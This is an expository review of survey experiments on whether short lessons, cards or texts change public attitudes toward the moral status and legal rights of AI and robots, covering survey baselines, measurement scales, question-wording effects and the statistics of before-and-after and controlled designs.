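# Effects of brief educational interventions on attitudes toward the moral status of AI and robots

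## What these studies test and where public opinion starts

Some experiments test whether a short lesson changes people's views on the moral and legal standing of artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Researchers give participants a few minutes of text, video or conversation, ask for their views, and compare the answers with those the participants gave earlier or with those of people who saw something else. The results are evidence of how firmly the public holds its views about robot rights and machine minds, and of which kinds of material shift them.

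Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, put such questions to US residents online. A participant reads a statement saying that robots should be able to own assets and picks one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The participant then reads six to nine cards about legal personhood, one per screen. One card might explain that New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person. Participants spent an average of about 97.5 seconds on the cards. The participant then rates asset ownership by robots again. The researchers record a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" as a one-point change towards robot rights, although the participant still opposes them.

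That one point could have several explanations. The participant may have learned that the law already lets things other than humans own property, without thinking any better of robots. Or the participant may now think that robots matter morally, or may have just guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Telling these explanations apart requires distinctions that everyday talk of "robot rights" doesn't make.

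### Moral status, legal personhood, sentience and moral consideration

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it and not merely damage it. *Legal personhood* is the status of having rights or duties under the law. *Sentience* is the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. *Moral consideration* is the degree to which a person thinks a being's interests should count. A survey can measure moral consideration because it is an attitude, but cannot measure whether a robot has moral status or is sentient.

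A company is a legal person that can sue, own property and sign contracts, even though it isn't sentient. Enslaved people suffered and had full moral status, but the law classed them as property. Lima and colleagues point out that a legal person need not have every legal right. Children are legal persons but cannot vote, and a robot could in principle hold one right without the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything can have moral status without sentience. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 academic works and found that scholars seemed to invoke sentience or consciousness most often as the deciding criterion. Others proposed autonomy, rationality or dignity. Luciano Floridi's "information ethics" gives intrinsic moral value to every entity considered as an informational object, presumably including thermostats.

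Ordinary people also extend some moral consideration to things they think cannot feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they rated AI systems higher than a rock on moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

People can also support protecting robots without believing that robots have moral status. The robotics researcher Kate Darling has proposed protecting social robots from cruelty for the sake of humans, drawing on Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to one another. Harris and Anthis, who use "moral consideration" as a broad label for this family of questions, likewise caution that the term need not imply that an entity has moral value of its own.

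*Mind attribution* is a person's judgement that something can think or feel. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, distinguishes this judgement from the question of whether the thing does think or feel. Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody can currently settle whether AI systems are conscious, because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, but that researchers can study perceived consciousness with existing methods. The experiments on brief interventions all study perception, so they can show whether a lecture on machine minds changes the audience's opinions, but not whether machines have minds.

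### What counts as a brief intervention

A brief intervention is material that participants receive once, before or between survey questions, and that takes minutes. A university course or months of talking to a chatbot would not count, though either might change attitudes more than a few cards do.

The material can inform, argue or evoke sympathy. Informative material supplies facts or descriptions and leaves the moral conclusion to the reader. In the second experiment of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), 256 participants read one of two matched sets of facts about an AI named Corion. Of these, 123 read that Corion was sentient, with details of its perception, feelings, emotions and moods, and 133 read that it was not sentient. Argumentative material gives reasons for a conclusion, as when a lecturer defends the claim that a machine could have a mind.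 Material that evokes sympathy may contain no reasons. For example, Lima and colleagues mention a viral video of humans kicking over a robot inspired by the machines of the company Boston Dynamics. Thousands of viewers called it abusive.

In practice, informing people overlaps with arguing for a position. Lima and colleagues designed their cards to correct misconceptions, and the cards state facts about existing law. But the researchers concede that the cards lean somewhat towards robot rights, and true facts that all support one side can persuade much as an argument does. Whether an intervention informs or argues affects how to interpret a change in attitudes. If correct information alone changes people's minds, some of their opposition may have rested on a mistake, but a change caused by a sad story does not support that conclusion.

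Researchers compare results using a *standardised effect size*, which is the difference between two average answers divided by a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. An effect size of 0.25 means the two averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, whether the answer scale had five points or a hundred.

### The European debate of 2017

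The European Parliament prompted much of researchers' interest in public opinion on robot rights. A draft report considered a status of "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". Experts objected, and according to Lima and colleagues the final text referred instead to "a specific legal status" for sufficiently autonomous robots. But the passage Harris and Anthis quote from the 2017 resolution still allowed the most sophisticated autonomous robots to have "the status of electronic persons" in the long run. In the same year, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia, and Tokyo gave residence to a chatbot named Shibuya Mirai.

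Much of the case for electronic personhood was practical and had little to do with what robots might feel. When a machine that keeps learning causes harm nobody foresaw, it can be unclear who should pay. Supporters hoped to solve this problem by making the machine a legal person. They also expected that limiting people's liability would encourage innovation, as it had with companies.

Critics answered that legal status for robots would make the gap worse. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that it would draw attention away from humans and towards what are only tools. People might also use robots to avoid liability. And a court would struggle to punish a robot, which has, in one critic's phrase, "a body to kick, but no soul to damn", and no money to pay a fine. One proposed reply was to let robots hold assets, so that courts could fine them as they fine companies. This proposal is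 why the 2020 questionnaire asked about robots owning property.

Another objection was that robots cannot be legal persons because they are not human. Lima and colleagues treat this as a plain error that a few cards can correct, since companies and the Whanganui River are already legal persons. But a participant who worries about liability shields could learn all about the river and still have no reason to answer differently.

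### Where opinion starts

According to *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand mostly found that only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. The most recent figures come from the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which covers the fifth wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute questioned 1,344 US adults in November 2026, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It is a think tank whose stated goal is to widen humanity's moral circle, the set of beings that people think deserve moral consideration, so the fall in concern for AI welfare runs against its goal.

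*Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, a news report by Gault (2026), gives further 2026 figures. The 2021 figure for a ban comes from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

| Share of US adults who think that | 2021 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% | Sentience Institute |
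| sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 64% | Sentience Institute |
| welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 59% | 51% | Sentience Institute |
| sentient AI will harm humans | 69% | 82% | Gault |
| there should be a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% | Pauketat and colleagues; Sentience Institute |

Belief that today's AI is sentient has changed little in five years, while goodwill towards sentient machines has fallen. The share of people who saw AI as having feelings and emotions rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to its 2021 level by 2026. Each wave of the survey used a new sample, so the survey can show changes in overall public opinion but not which individuals changed their minds.

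Support also depends heavily on what people are asked to grant AI. In November 2026, according to Gault's figures, 64% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only 37% wanted AI inside the moral circle, 31% supported legal rights for it, and 85% wanted it subservient to humans. In the questions about respect and welfare standards, respondents are told to suppose that the AI is sentient. Many therefore seem willing to accept that premise and still refuse AI rights, so an intervention that only persuaded them that machines can feel might not change their answers about rights. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that earlier studies found more moral consideration for AI when researchers described it as able to feel, but that it was unclear how far this carried over to legal protection.

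Many people are unsure whether machines feel anything now. Pauketat and colleagues report that in the AIMS survey wave of November and December 2024, 17% of respondents said that sentient AI already exists, 45% said it does not, and 38% were not sure. When asked whether sentient AI is possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no, and 40% were not sure.

Other surveys seem to contradict this. In a study published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming questioned 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. According to Comșa's summary, the majority attributed "some possibility" of consciousness to such systems, which became "most people say yes" in the headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* A respondent who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that ChatGPT has experiences would belong to that majority, and could consistently answer "no" or "not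 sure" in the AIMS survey.

Asking for probabilities avoids some of this trouble. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that did this with a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Dreksler and colleagues used "subjective experience" to mean having a point of view of one's own from which things are experienced, which is broader than sentience because it includes perceiving as well as pleasure and pain. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it, 30% that one would by 2034, and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. Individual answers varied enormously. The public's average for the present was 16%, well above the median, because a minority gave high odds. The median member of the public also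 gave a 25% chance that AI will *never* have subjective experience, compared with 10% among researchers.

The median respondent wanted to be 67% confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration (65% among the researchers). Dreksler and colleagues then asked what people would grant a system if they were confident it had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that it should have respect, legal protection, and the kind of care people give pets. Strong majorities wanted it to carry responsibilities, such as answering for its actions. Freedom of expression, citizenship and the vote were among the least popular items. Both groups split over whether to protect the system's welfare for its own sake, which is as close as these questions come to moral status in the strict sense. Support for protecting such systems was far lower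 than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

Question format can change these results by more than most interventions can be expected to. In late 2024, 66% of the AIMS sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In May 2024, only 31% of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Part of the difference may arise because the AIMS percentages exclude everyone who chose "no opinion", while the other survey's five-point scale had a neutral midpoint that undecided respondents could choose. The wording also differed, and "sentient AI" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience". To find out whether a text has moved people from the national baseline, a researcher has to use the baseline survey's exact question and answer options.

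Results also depend on who takes part, and researchers in this field often recruit through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for studies. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,510 Prolific users, recruited through the site's "representative sample" option, and to their national sample of 1,099 people. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, and 11% of them thought sentient AI already existed, against 17% nationally. Age, income, politics, experience with AI and the other characteristics in the researchers' model accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so reweighting a Prolific sample to match the national population would not close it. The researchers warn that a message that persuades people on Prolific might persuade fewer in the general population.

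## Choosing the question: rights, moral concern or belief in a robot's mind

A researcher planning one of these experiments has to decide which opinion to measure, because a questionnaire can detect changes only in the opinions it covers. A text might make participants more willing to let robots own property, more worried about harming them, or more convinced that robots can feel.

### What a study can measure

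The most concrete outcome to measure is agreement with specific legal rights. Lima and colleagues used eleven, with statements such as "Robots should receive payment for their work". In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2021), de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks drew up a list of twenty from human rights treaties, a draft declaration on animal rights, corporate law and writing on robots. They adapted the rights to machines, so the right to food became access to energy, and the right to education became a right to develop new capabilities. Such items are directly relevant to policy, but people can agree with them for purely practical reasons, such as making robots able to pay fines.

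General moral concern is closer to the question of whether robots matter. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, measured it with a single item. Participants rated how much moral concern they thought they should show to each of several groups, including dogs, rocks, family and "emulations" (software copies of human brains), from 1 ("none at all") to 7 ("a great deal"). A longer alternative is Banks and Bowman's 18-item scale from 2023, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024). One item is "This robot should be treated as an equal." That item refers to a single robot, and a participant may warm to one robot without changing their mind about robots in general. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, point out that researchers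 have typically assumed that responses to an individual robot carry over to the whole group.

Researchers can also measure *substratism*, which Ladak, Wilks and Anthis define as prejudice against an entity because of the substrate, or material, in which its mind exists. Their Substratism Scale adapts six statements from a scale of prejudice against animals, including "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." Participants answer from 1 to 7, and a higher average means more prejudice. They answered the six items consistently (Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). But a participant who believes that no machine can feel anything would also agree with the sample item, and that belief is about minds rather than materials. A participant could also come to think that artificial beings matter a good deal, still rank them below humans, and give this item the same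 answer as before.

Mind attribution items contain no moral questions. *Exploratory Investigation of the Effects of Perspective Taking and Awareness of Vulnerability* used an 18-item scale with questions such as "To what extent are robots able to experience joy?" Pauketat and Anthis used six 0-to-100 sliders, three for cognitive capacities such as "thinking analytically" and three for emotional ones such as "having feelings". Participants gave the AI of 2021 an average score of 36 and the AI of the future an average of 55. Answers about thinking and feeling formed separate clusters, so a study that averages all six sliders could record a rise in mind attribution when participants have only raised their opinion of machine reasoning.

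For the last kind of outcome, participants judge how bad it would be to harm an AI compared with doing the same harm to a person. Pauketat and Anthis used a closely related item, asking whether artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("definitely"). The average was 1.9 for current AI and 3.2 for future AI. A low answer is ambiguous, since the participant may think that the AI has no feelings or that its feelings count for little. The data suggest that the item's meaning also changed with the timeframe. Answers about current AI were associated mainly with beliefs about whether AI has emotions, while answers about future AI were associated mainly with support for fairness and rights.

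### Why one answer can change without the others

These outcomes are related, but some only loosely. Pauketat and Anthis analysed answers from 283 US participants, recruited through Prolific, who completed all of their measures. People who attributed more mind to current AI tended to support more rights for AI (a correlation of 0.43), but differences in mind attribution statistically explained only about 18% of the variation in support for rights. Mind attribution to current AI had almost no correlation (0.08) with the breadth of a person's moral circle, measured by how close to its centre participants placed robots, refugees, chickens and other entities.

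Other outcomes overlapped heavily. Support for rights correlated at −0.81 with moral exclusion, which the researchers measured with reverse-scored items such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too." In Ladak, Wilks and Anthis's study, substratism correlated at −0.67 with moral concern for emulations.

Even if two attitudes are strongly correlated across people, changing one may not change the other. In Pauketat and Anthis's survey, people who identified as science fiction fans attributed more mind to future AI and were less inclined to exclude AI from moral consideration. Their enthusiasm for science fiction might produce both attitudes. If so, a lecture that convinced non-fans that machines could have minds, without making them enthusiastic about science fiction, might not change their moral views.

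Beliefs about whether an AI can feel may carry over into moral views. Ladak and colleagues (2025) found that perceived capacity for experience was more strongly associated with moral patiency for AIs than for non-AIs. The same was true of perceived agency, the capacity to think and act, so the result is not specific to feeling. It also comes from an exploratory analysis of correlated ratings. Banks's *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* tested whether people who meet a humanoid robot for the first time judge its mind, morality and trustworthiness together. One study confirmed that they do, but Banks describes the link as unstable and the overall evidence as mixed.

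Support for rights also consists of more than one attitude. De Graaf and colleagues surveyed 200 US participants in April 2020. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, separated the rights into two groups. Thirteen "sociopolitical" rights, including voting, owning property and fair wages, averaged 3.4 out of 7, below the midpoint. Five "computing" rights, including energy, updates and freedom from abuse, averaged 5.1. The researchers suspected that some participants read the computing items as operating requirements rather than rights and saw abuse as damage to someone else's property. A longer article with 439 participants, also titled *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, again found two groups.

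Different beliefs predicted support for each group of rights. De Graaf and colleagues sorted their participants into four clusters. In two clusters, the belief that future robots would have emotions was the only significant predictor of support for sociopolitical rights. In three, support for computing rights was associated with the belief that robots would be able to learn, communicate and move about. A text about machine emotions might therefore affect views on voting but not on software updates, and averaging over all twenty rights would dilute the effect.

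### Two published scales and their gaps

Researchers can use an existing scale instead of writing new items. Katz, Mays and Cummings (2024) developed the Robot Rights and Responsibilities scale to measure the general population's views. Their exploratory factor analysis yielded three factors, which agreed with theoretically related measures. All the items are listed under *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue with assessments of how well researchers developed questionnaires on human–robot interaction.

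The final scale has 30 items with seven answer options:

- Nineteen concern rights, for example "Robots should be allowed to vote."
- Five concern responsibilities, for example "Robots have a responsibility to respect human life."
- Six concern capabilities, for example "It is OK to create robots that can jump higher than any person can."

The scale met 11 of the database's 13 criteria. The developers reported their initial items, how they removed some of them, and tests of reliability and validity. But they had fewer than ten participants for each initial item, and the reviewers judged that the final items did not capture the concept as the developers had defined it, which was attitudes to robots' entitlement to rights. The reviewers give no reason, but the capability items are a likely one, since they concern what humans may build rather than what robots are owed. A text that made people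 both friendlier to robot rights and more nervous about powerful robots could leave the 30-item average unchanged, so an intervention study should report the scale's three parts separately.

The nineteen rights also omit protection from cruelty, the only right that Lima and colleagues' participants favoured before reading anything. The nearest item would allow robots to sue anyone who commits crimes against them. The scale does not measure whether people think robots can feel. None of the database's 13 criteria concerns whether scores change when people change their minds. A scale that reliably separates robot enthusiasts from sceptics can still be too coarse to detect the effect of a five-minute text.

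The Moral Concern for Robots Scale comes closer to measuring moral status. Nomura, Kanda and Yamada introduced it in *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (2019) to measure how far people think robots matter morally and should be cared for and protected. In an online survey of 200 people, its scores agreed with related measures taken at the same time (concurrent validity) and predicted people's intentions to behave helpfully, although intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

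The 2019 paper is hard to build on. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), the paper reports reliability and validity but omits the initial and final items, how strongly each item was tied to the scale, how the researchers discarded items, and any follow-up test of the scale's structure. Without the items, a reader cannot check whether a rise in moral concern came from beliefs about a robot's standing or from a wish to protect robots for other reasons, such as Darling's worry that cruelty to robots could spread to humans.

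### How wording changes the answer

Lima and colleagues worded each of the eleven rights in three ways. In the *indirect* wording, the machine was the object of the sentence, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs." In the *direct* wording, it was the subject, as in "Robots should receive payment for their work." The *explicit* wording added the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work." The survey software randomly selected a wording for each statement before participants read the cards about legal personhood, and did so again afterwards.

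The table compares the effect of wording on initial support with the average effect of the cards. Both columns use Hedges' g, a standardised effect size corrected for small samples. "More than" marks a minimum, because that wording differed from both alternatives and the researchers reported the smaller gap.

| Right | Effect of wording before the cards | Average effect of the cards |
|---|---|---|
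| To enter contracts | Indirect raised support by more than 0.462 | 0.222 |
| Against cruel treatment | Explicit lowered support by more than 0.389 | 0.028 |
| To choose an occupation | Indirect raised support by more than 0.360 | 0.150 |
| To life | Indirect lowered support by more than 0.213 | 0.235 |
| To sue and be sued | Indirect raised support by 0.197 compared with explicit | 0.209 |
| To copyright | Explicit raised support by more than 0.184 | 0.099 |
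| To freedom of speech | Explicit lowered support by more than 0.184 | 0.152 |
| To privacy | Explicit lowered support by more than 0.182 | 0.124 |
| To hold assets | Indirect raised support by more than 0.157 | 0.252 |
| To payment for work | Explicit raised support by more than 0.075 | 0.222 |
| To a nationality | Explicit lowered support by more than 0.065 | 0.223 |

Wording made more difference than the cards did on average for at least six of the eleven rights, and about twice as much difference for contracts. Even the most effective set of cards, which described companies and other non-human legal persons, changed support for contracts by only 0.442.

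The conclusion drawn from the cruelty item can depend heavily on one word. Initial support averaged 0.17 across all three wordings, on a scale from −2 to 2, so Lima and colleagues describe participants as favouring this right. Judging from their figures, answers had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, so the explicit wording, "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment", lowered support by at least half a point. If about a third of participants saw each wording, those who saw this one were probably slightly opposed on average. The researchers concluded that people reject cruelty to robots but do not think a right is a reasonable way to prevent it.

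No single explanation fits all eleven items. Lima and colleagues suggest that indirect wording often raised support because it seemed to place a duty on existing legal persons instead of granting something to a machine. Yet it lowered support for the right to life, perhaps because "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" would forbid owners to switch off their own machines. Some indirect statements also made a different claim from the direct versions. "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" could describe what the law allows, and a participant could agree with it while thinking that the law should change.

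When a study measures attitudes twice, a change in the question's wording can look like a change in attitudes. Suppose a researcher asked before a lecture about a robot's "right" against cruelty, and afterward about whether anyone should treat robots cruelly. On the 2020 figures, the new wording alone could produce an apparent gain of more than 0.389, about fourteen times the average effect of the cards on that item. To avoid this, the researcher would need to use identical wording both times or choose the wording at random each time.

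Using identical wording before and after the material gives a cleaner measure of each person's change, but participants may remember their first answer and repeat it, and the result may hold only for that wording. Choosing the wording at random each time makes the result less dependent on one phrase, and differences in wording balance out across a large sample, though not within one person. If the three wordings are equally likely each time, two-thirds of the before-and-after pairs will not match, and in those pairs a person's change in stance will mix the effect of the material with the effect of the phrasing.

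Wording mattered less after the cards. The minimum gap for contracts fell from 0.462 to 0.164, and the gap for cruelty from 0.389 to 0.177. The cards may have led participants to think about legal status whatever the phrasing, or participants may have remembered answering the same question in other words. The smaller gap for contracts suggests that answers changed more among people who saw the less popular wordings, so a study using only indirect wording might have found the cards less effective.

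### Calling the machine "fully autonomous"

Lima and colleagues also varied the description of the machine. Some participants read about "robots" or "AI programs", and others about "fully autonomous" ones. Adding "fully autonomous" raised support for rights by 0.104 before the cards and 0.170 after them. It also made the change between the two measurements somewhat larger (0.134). Each participant saw the same description both times, so a switch of wording could not have created a false change. The choice between robots and AI programs made no significant difference overall.

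The effect fits earlier findings. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, studies have found more concern for AI when researchers emphasised its autonomy, human-likeness or helpfulness to others. It is less clear what participants took "autonomous" to mean. De Graaf and colleagues note that roboticists usually use the word for a system that makes decisions without a human in the loop, while in ethics it means being able to make meaningful choices about one's own life. Participants who had the robotics meaning in mind may have supported rights because no human would be in control, while those who had the ethical meaning in mind may have done so because the machine seemed more like a person.

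The autonomy label also complicates comparisons between studies. Pauketat and Anthis borrowed six of Lima and colleagues' items to measure support for AI rights. Their sample item, "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI," uses the label and avoids the word "right". Based on the 2020 evidence, both choices should produce more support than asking whether robots have a right against cruelty.

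## Choosing the comparison: before-and-after measurement and control groups

Suppose some people rate how much they agree that robots should be able to own assets, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). They read a few cards about legal personhood and then rate the same statement again. Their average rating rises from −0.70 to −0.30. Each person's *stance-change* is their rating after reading minus their rating before, so the average stance-change is 0.40.

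How much of that change the cards caused depends on what the same people would have answered the second time without reading the cards. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it, and some designs give much better estimates than others.

### One group measured before and after

The simplest design has no comparison group. The researcher assumes that without the cards people would have given the same answers again, and so attributes the whole 0.40 change to the cards.

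Answers can also change for reasons other than the intervention. Quantifying Health's *Solomon Four-Group Design*, an introductory web guide, lists several, including outside events ("history") and changes in the participants themselves, such as tiredness ("maturation"). Neither is likely to matter much when the two questions are ten minutes apart. A change in the measure itself ("instrumentation"), such as new wording the second time, can matter however short the study is. Answering a question once may also set people thinking about it, or help them guess what the researchers hope to find.

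Regression to the mean can mislead researchers about whose attitudes changed. Answers to attitude questions are partly noise. Someone who happens to pick "strongly disagree" the first time can only stay there or move up, so the most hostile participants will tend to give friendlier answers the second time even if the cards do nothing. A researcher without a control group who reports that the cards worked best on sceptics may have found only regression to the mean.

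In a version of the invented example with a control group, the researcher randomly picks some participants to read an equally long text about gardening instead. Their average also starts at −0.70 but rises to −0.55. The cards did not cause that rise of 0.15, so the best estimate of their effect is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Without the control group, the researcher would have put the effect at 0.40, which is 60% too high. If the control group's average had fallen, the estimate of 0.40 would have been too low.

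Research on robot teachers gives some idea of how large this error can be. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) collected 146 studies in which a physical robot helped teach cognitive skills such as vocabulary or mathematics. The table gives average effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples).

| Comparison | Average effect |
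|---|---|
| Scores after training and scores before it | 1.08 |
| Robot group and a group with no training | 0.75 |
| Robot group and a group with a sham task | 0.38 |
| Robot group and a group with a human teacher | 0.31 |
| Robot group and a group with a virtual interface, such as a tablet | 0.20 |

In nearly all the studies that tested both groups twice, the control group improved too. The gap between 1.08 and the other figures doesn't precisely measure the error, because the before-and-after figure comes from 108 studies and the controlled figures from 78, and the two sets only partly overlap. De Winter and colleagues also left out studies of attitude change. Uncontrolled studies of attitudes may exaggerate less, because a question about robot rights has no correct answer to learn, while pupils can get better at a vocabulary test just by taking it.

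The size of a controlled effect also depends on what the control group does. In a sham task, participants might play with the robot without receiving its lesson, or do unrelated puzzles. Robots had a smaller average advantage over sham tasks than over no training, but the two kinds of control were used in different studies, which may have differed in other ways. In an attitude experiment, comparing the cards with no reading would mix the effect of their content with the effect of reading something. Giving the control group an unrelated text of the same length would separate these effects.

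### Several materials without an untreated group

Some researchers give every participant something relevant to read but randomly assign them to different versions. In the experiment on the AI Corion, some participants read that it was sentient and others read that it was not. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute any difference between the groups to the descriptions. But they cannot tell whether the sentient description raised people's concern, the other description lowered it, or both.

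Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler's experiment on genetically modified organisms, in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), has the same limitation. They gave some participants a favourable message about preventing blindness and others an unfavourable one about uncertain health effects. Among US adults in a national sample who answered only after the message, support was 0.162 higher on a 0-to-1 scale in the group given the favourable message, but the unfavourable message could account for the whole difference.

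Two materials that produce the same result are just as hard to interpret, since both may have worked or neither. Measuring attitudes beforehand doesn't settle which. If another group in the invented example had read a different set of cards and also risen by 0.40, both sets would look effective, and no one could tell from the data that 0.15 of each rise would have happened anyway.

Researchers can save money by showing every participant both materials, in random order, and asking the question after each. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that averaging the treatment-control comparisons from the two rounds gives the true effect plus half of the *carryover gap*. This gap is the average influence of the control material on the next answer minus that of the treatment.

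Suppose the cards raise support by 0.25 and this effect lasts, while the gardening text has no effect. In the first round, people who have read the cards score 0.25 higher than the others. In the second round, everyone has read the cards, so the difference is zero. The average of the two differences is 0.125, half of the true effect, which matches the formula: 0.25 + (0 − 0.25)/2 = 0.125. This design understates a lesson's effect more when people remember the lesson better.

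A statistical test for the carryover gap offers little protection. Liu and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, it has less power than a test of the treatment effect that uses only the first round. The researcher can fall back on the first round, which is still a valid experiment by itself.

### Measuring only afterwards

In an after-only experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to read the cards or the gardening text and asks about robots owning assets once, at the end. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in their politics, taste for science fiction and everything else, so the control group's answers estimate what the card readers would have said without the cards. If asking beforehand makes no difference, the averages in the invented example should be about −0.30 and −0.55, which gives the same effect of 0.25. According to Liu and Zhang, the after-only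 experiment is still the default design in political science.

According to Jordan and colleagues, an after-only estimate is unbiased if randomisation succeeds, one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's answers, and dropout doesn't differ between the groups. The last condition can easily fail in an online study. If people who dislike the idea of robot rights close the browser halfway through the cards, the remaining card readers will look friendlier towards robots even though nobody has changed their mind. Without a first measurement, the researcher can't check whether those who left were more hostile than those who stayed.

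An after-only experiment also provides no stance-change for any individual, and it needs many participants. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the effect is real. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.30 takes about 175 people per group, and an effect of 0.14 takes about 800. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

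Small effects are realistic for these interventions. An after-only experiment would need about 20,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.028, the smallest average effect of Lima and colleagues' cards.

### How a first measurement adds precision

Much of the noise in an after-only experiment comes from differences in the views people held before reading anything. If the researcher measures those views first, a regression can predict each person's second answer from their first, and the researcher can compare the groups on the variation that remains. When the two answers have a correlation of r, the first accounts for r² of the variance in the second, leaving 1 − r². The required sample shrinks to the same fraction of its original size. With r = 0.7, that fraction is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the first measurement roughly halves the required sample.

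| Design | People per group to detect 0.30 | People per group to detect 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| After-only | 175 | 801 |
| First measurement, r = 0.5 | 131 | 601 |
| First measurement, r = 0.7 | 89 | 409 |
| First measurement, r = 0.9 | 34 | 153 |

Many researchers subtract the control group's average change in stance from the treated group's, as in the invented example. This is easier to explain but less precise. If answers are equally spread out both times, subtraction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). At r = 0.7 this factor is 0.60, so detecting an effect of 0.30 takes 105 people per group instead of 89. When r is below 0.5, subtracting the first answers gives a less precise estimate than ignoring them.

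The correlation (r) depends partly on the questionnaire. An average over several items is usually less noisy than one five-point item, so it should give a higher r. Choosing the wording at random each time, as Lima and colleagues did, probably lowers r.

Jordan and colleagues directly measured how much precision is gained by asking the question beforehand. They repeated six published political experiments with 13,163 US adults and decided at random, for each person and experiment, whether to ask it before as well as after. In the three experiments that gave treated and control participants different material, asking beforehand cut the standard error by a median of 41% at equal sample sizes. An after-only study would need almost three times as many people to be as precise. In the formula, a 41% reduction corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

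A controlled experiment can support the claim that the cards caused a difference of 0.25 even if it measures attitudes only afterwards. Measuring them beforehand as well gives a smaller margin of error and lets the researcher correct for chance differences between the groups, for instance if the card readers were already slightly friendlier to robots.

### Whether asking first distorts the result

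Measuring attitudes before the intervention adds this precision but could also introduce bias. Participants who have just ticked "strongly disagree" may want to appear consistent, or the first question may change how they read the material. The control group answers the first question too, so comparing the groups removes any effect that is equal in both. Liu and Zhang consider it plausible that the average effect of a shared first measurement is similar across groups. The comparison would still be biased if answering the question first changed how strongly people respond to the material.

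Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this by comparing designs directly in six studies. Repeated-measurement designs tended to give the same results as the usual designs, but with much greater precision, and the researchers encouraged others to use them. Liu and Zhang report that within four years, 83 peer-reviewed studies had cited the article to justify measuring more than once.

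The larger study by Jordan and colleagues did find a distortion. They ran each of six experiments in three samples, one from a probability-based national panel and two from the commercial sites Prolific and Lucid, for a total of 18 comparisons. Asking first shrank the estimated effect in 16 of them. The average reduction was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. Even with more than 4,000 people in each sample, only five of the 16 reductions were individually statistically significant. Clifford and colleagues' smaller studies could therefore easily have missed a distortion of this size.

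One of the six experiments closely resembles a brief educational intervention. Some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget, and then everyone rated their support for aid on a 0-to-1 scale. Without a measurement of support beforehand, learning this fact raised support by 0.089 in the national panel, 0.111 on Prolific and 0.063 on Lucid. With a measurement beforehand, the effects were 0.065, 0.068 and 0.056, respectively. The difference between the two designs was significant only on Prolific.

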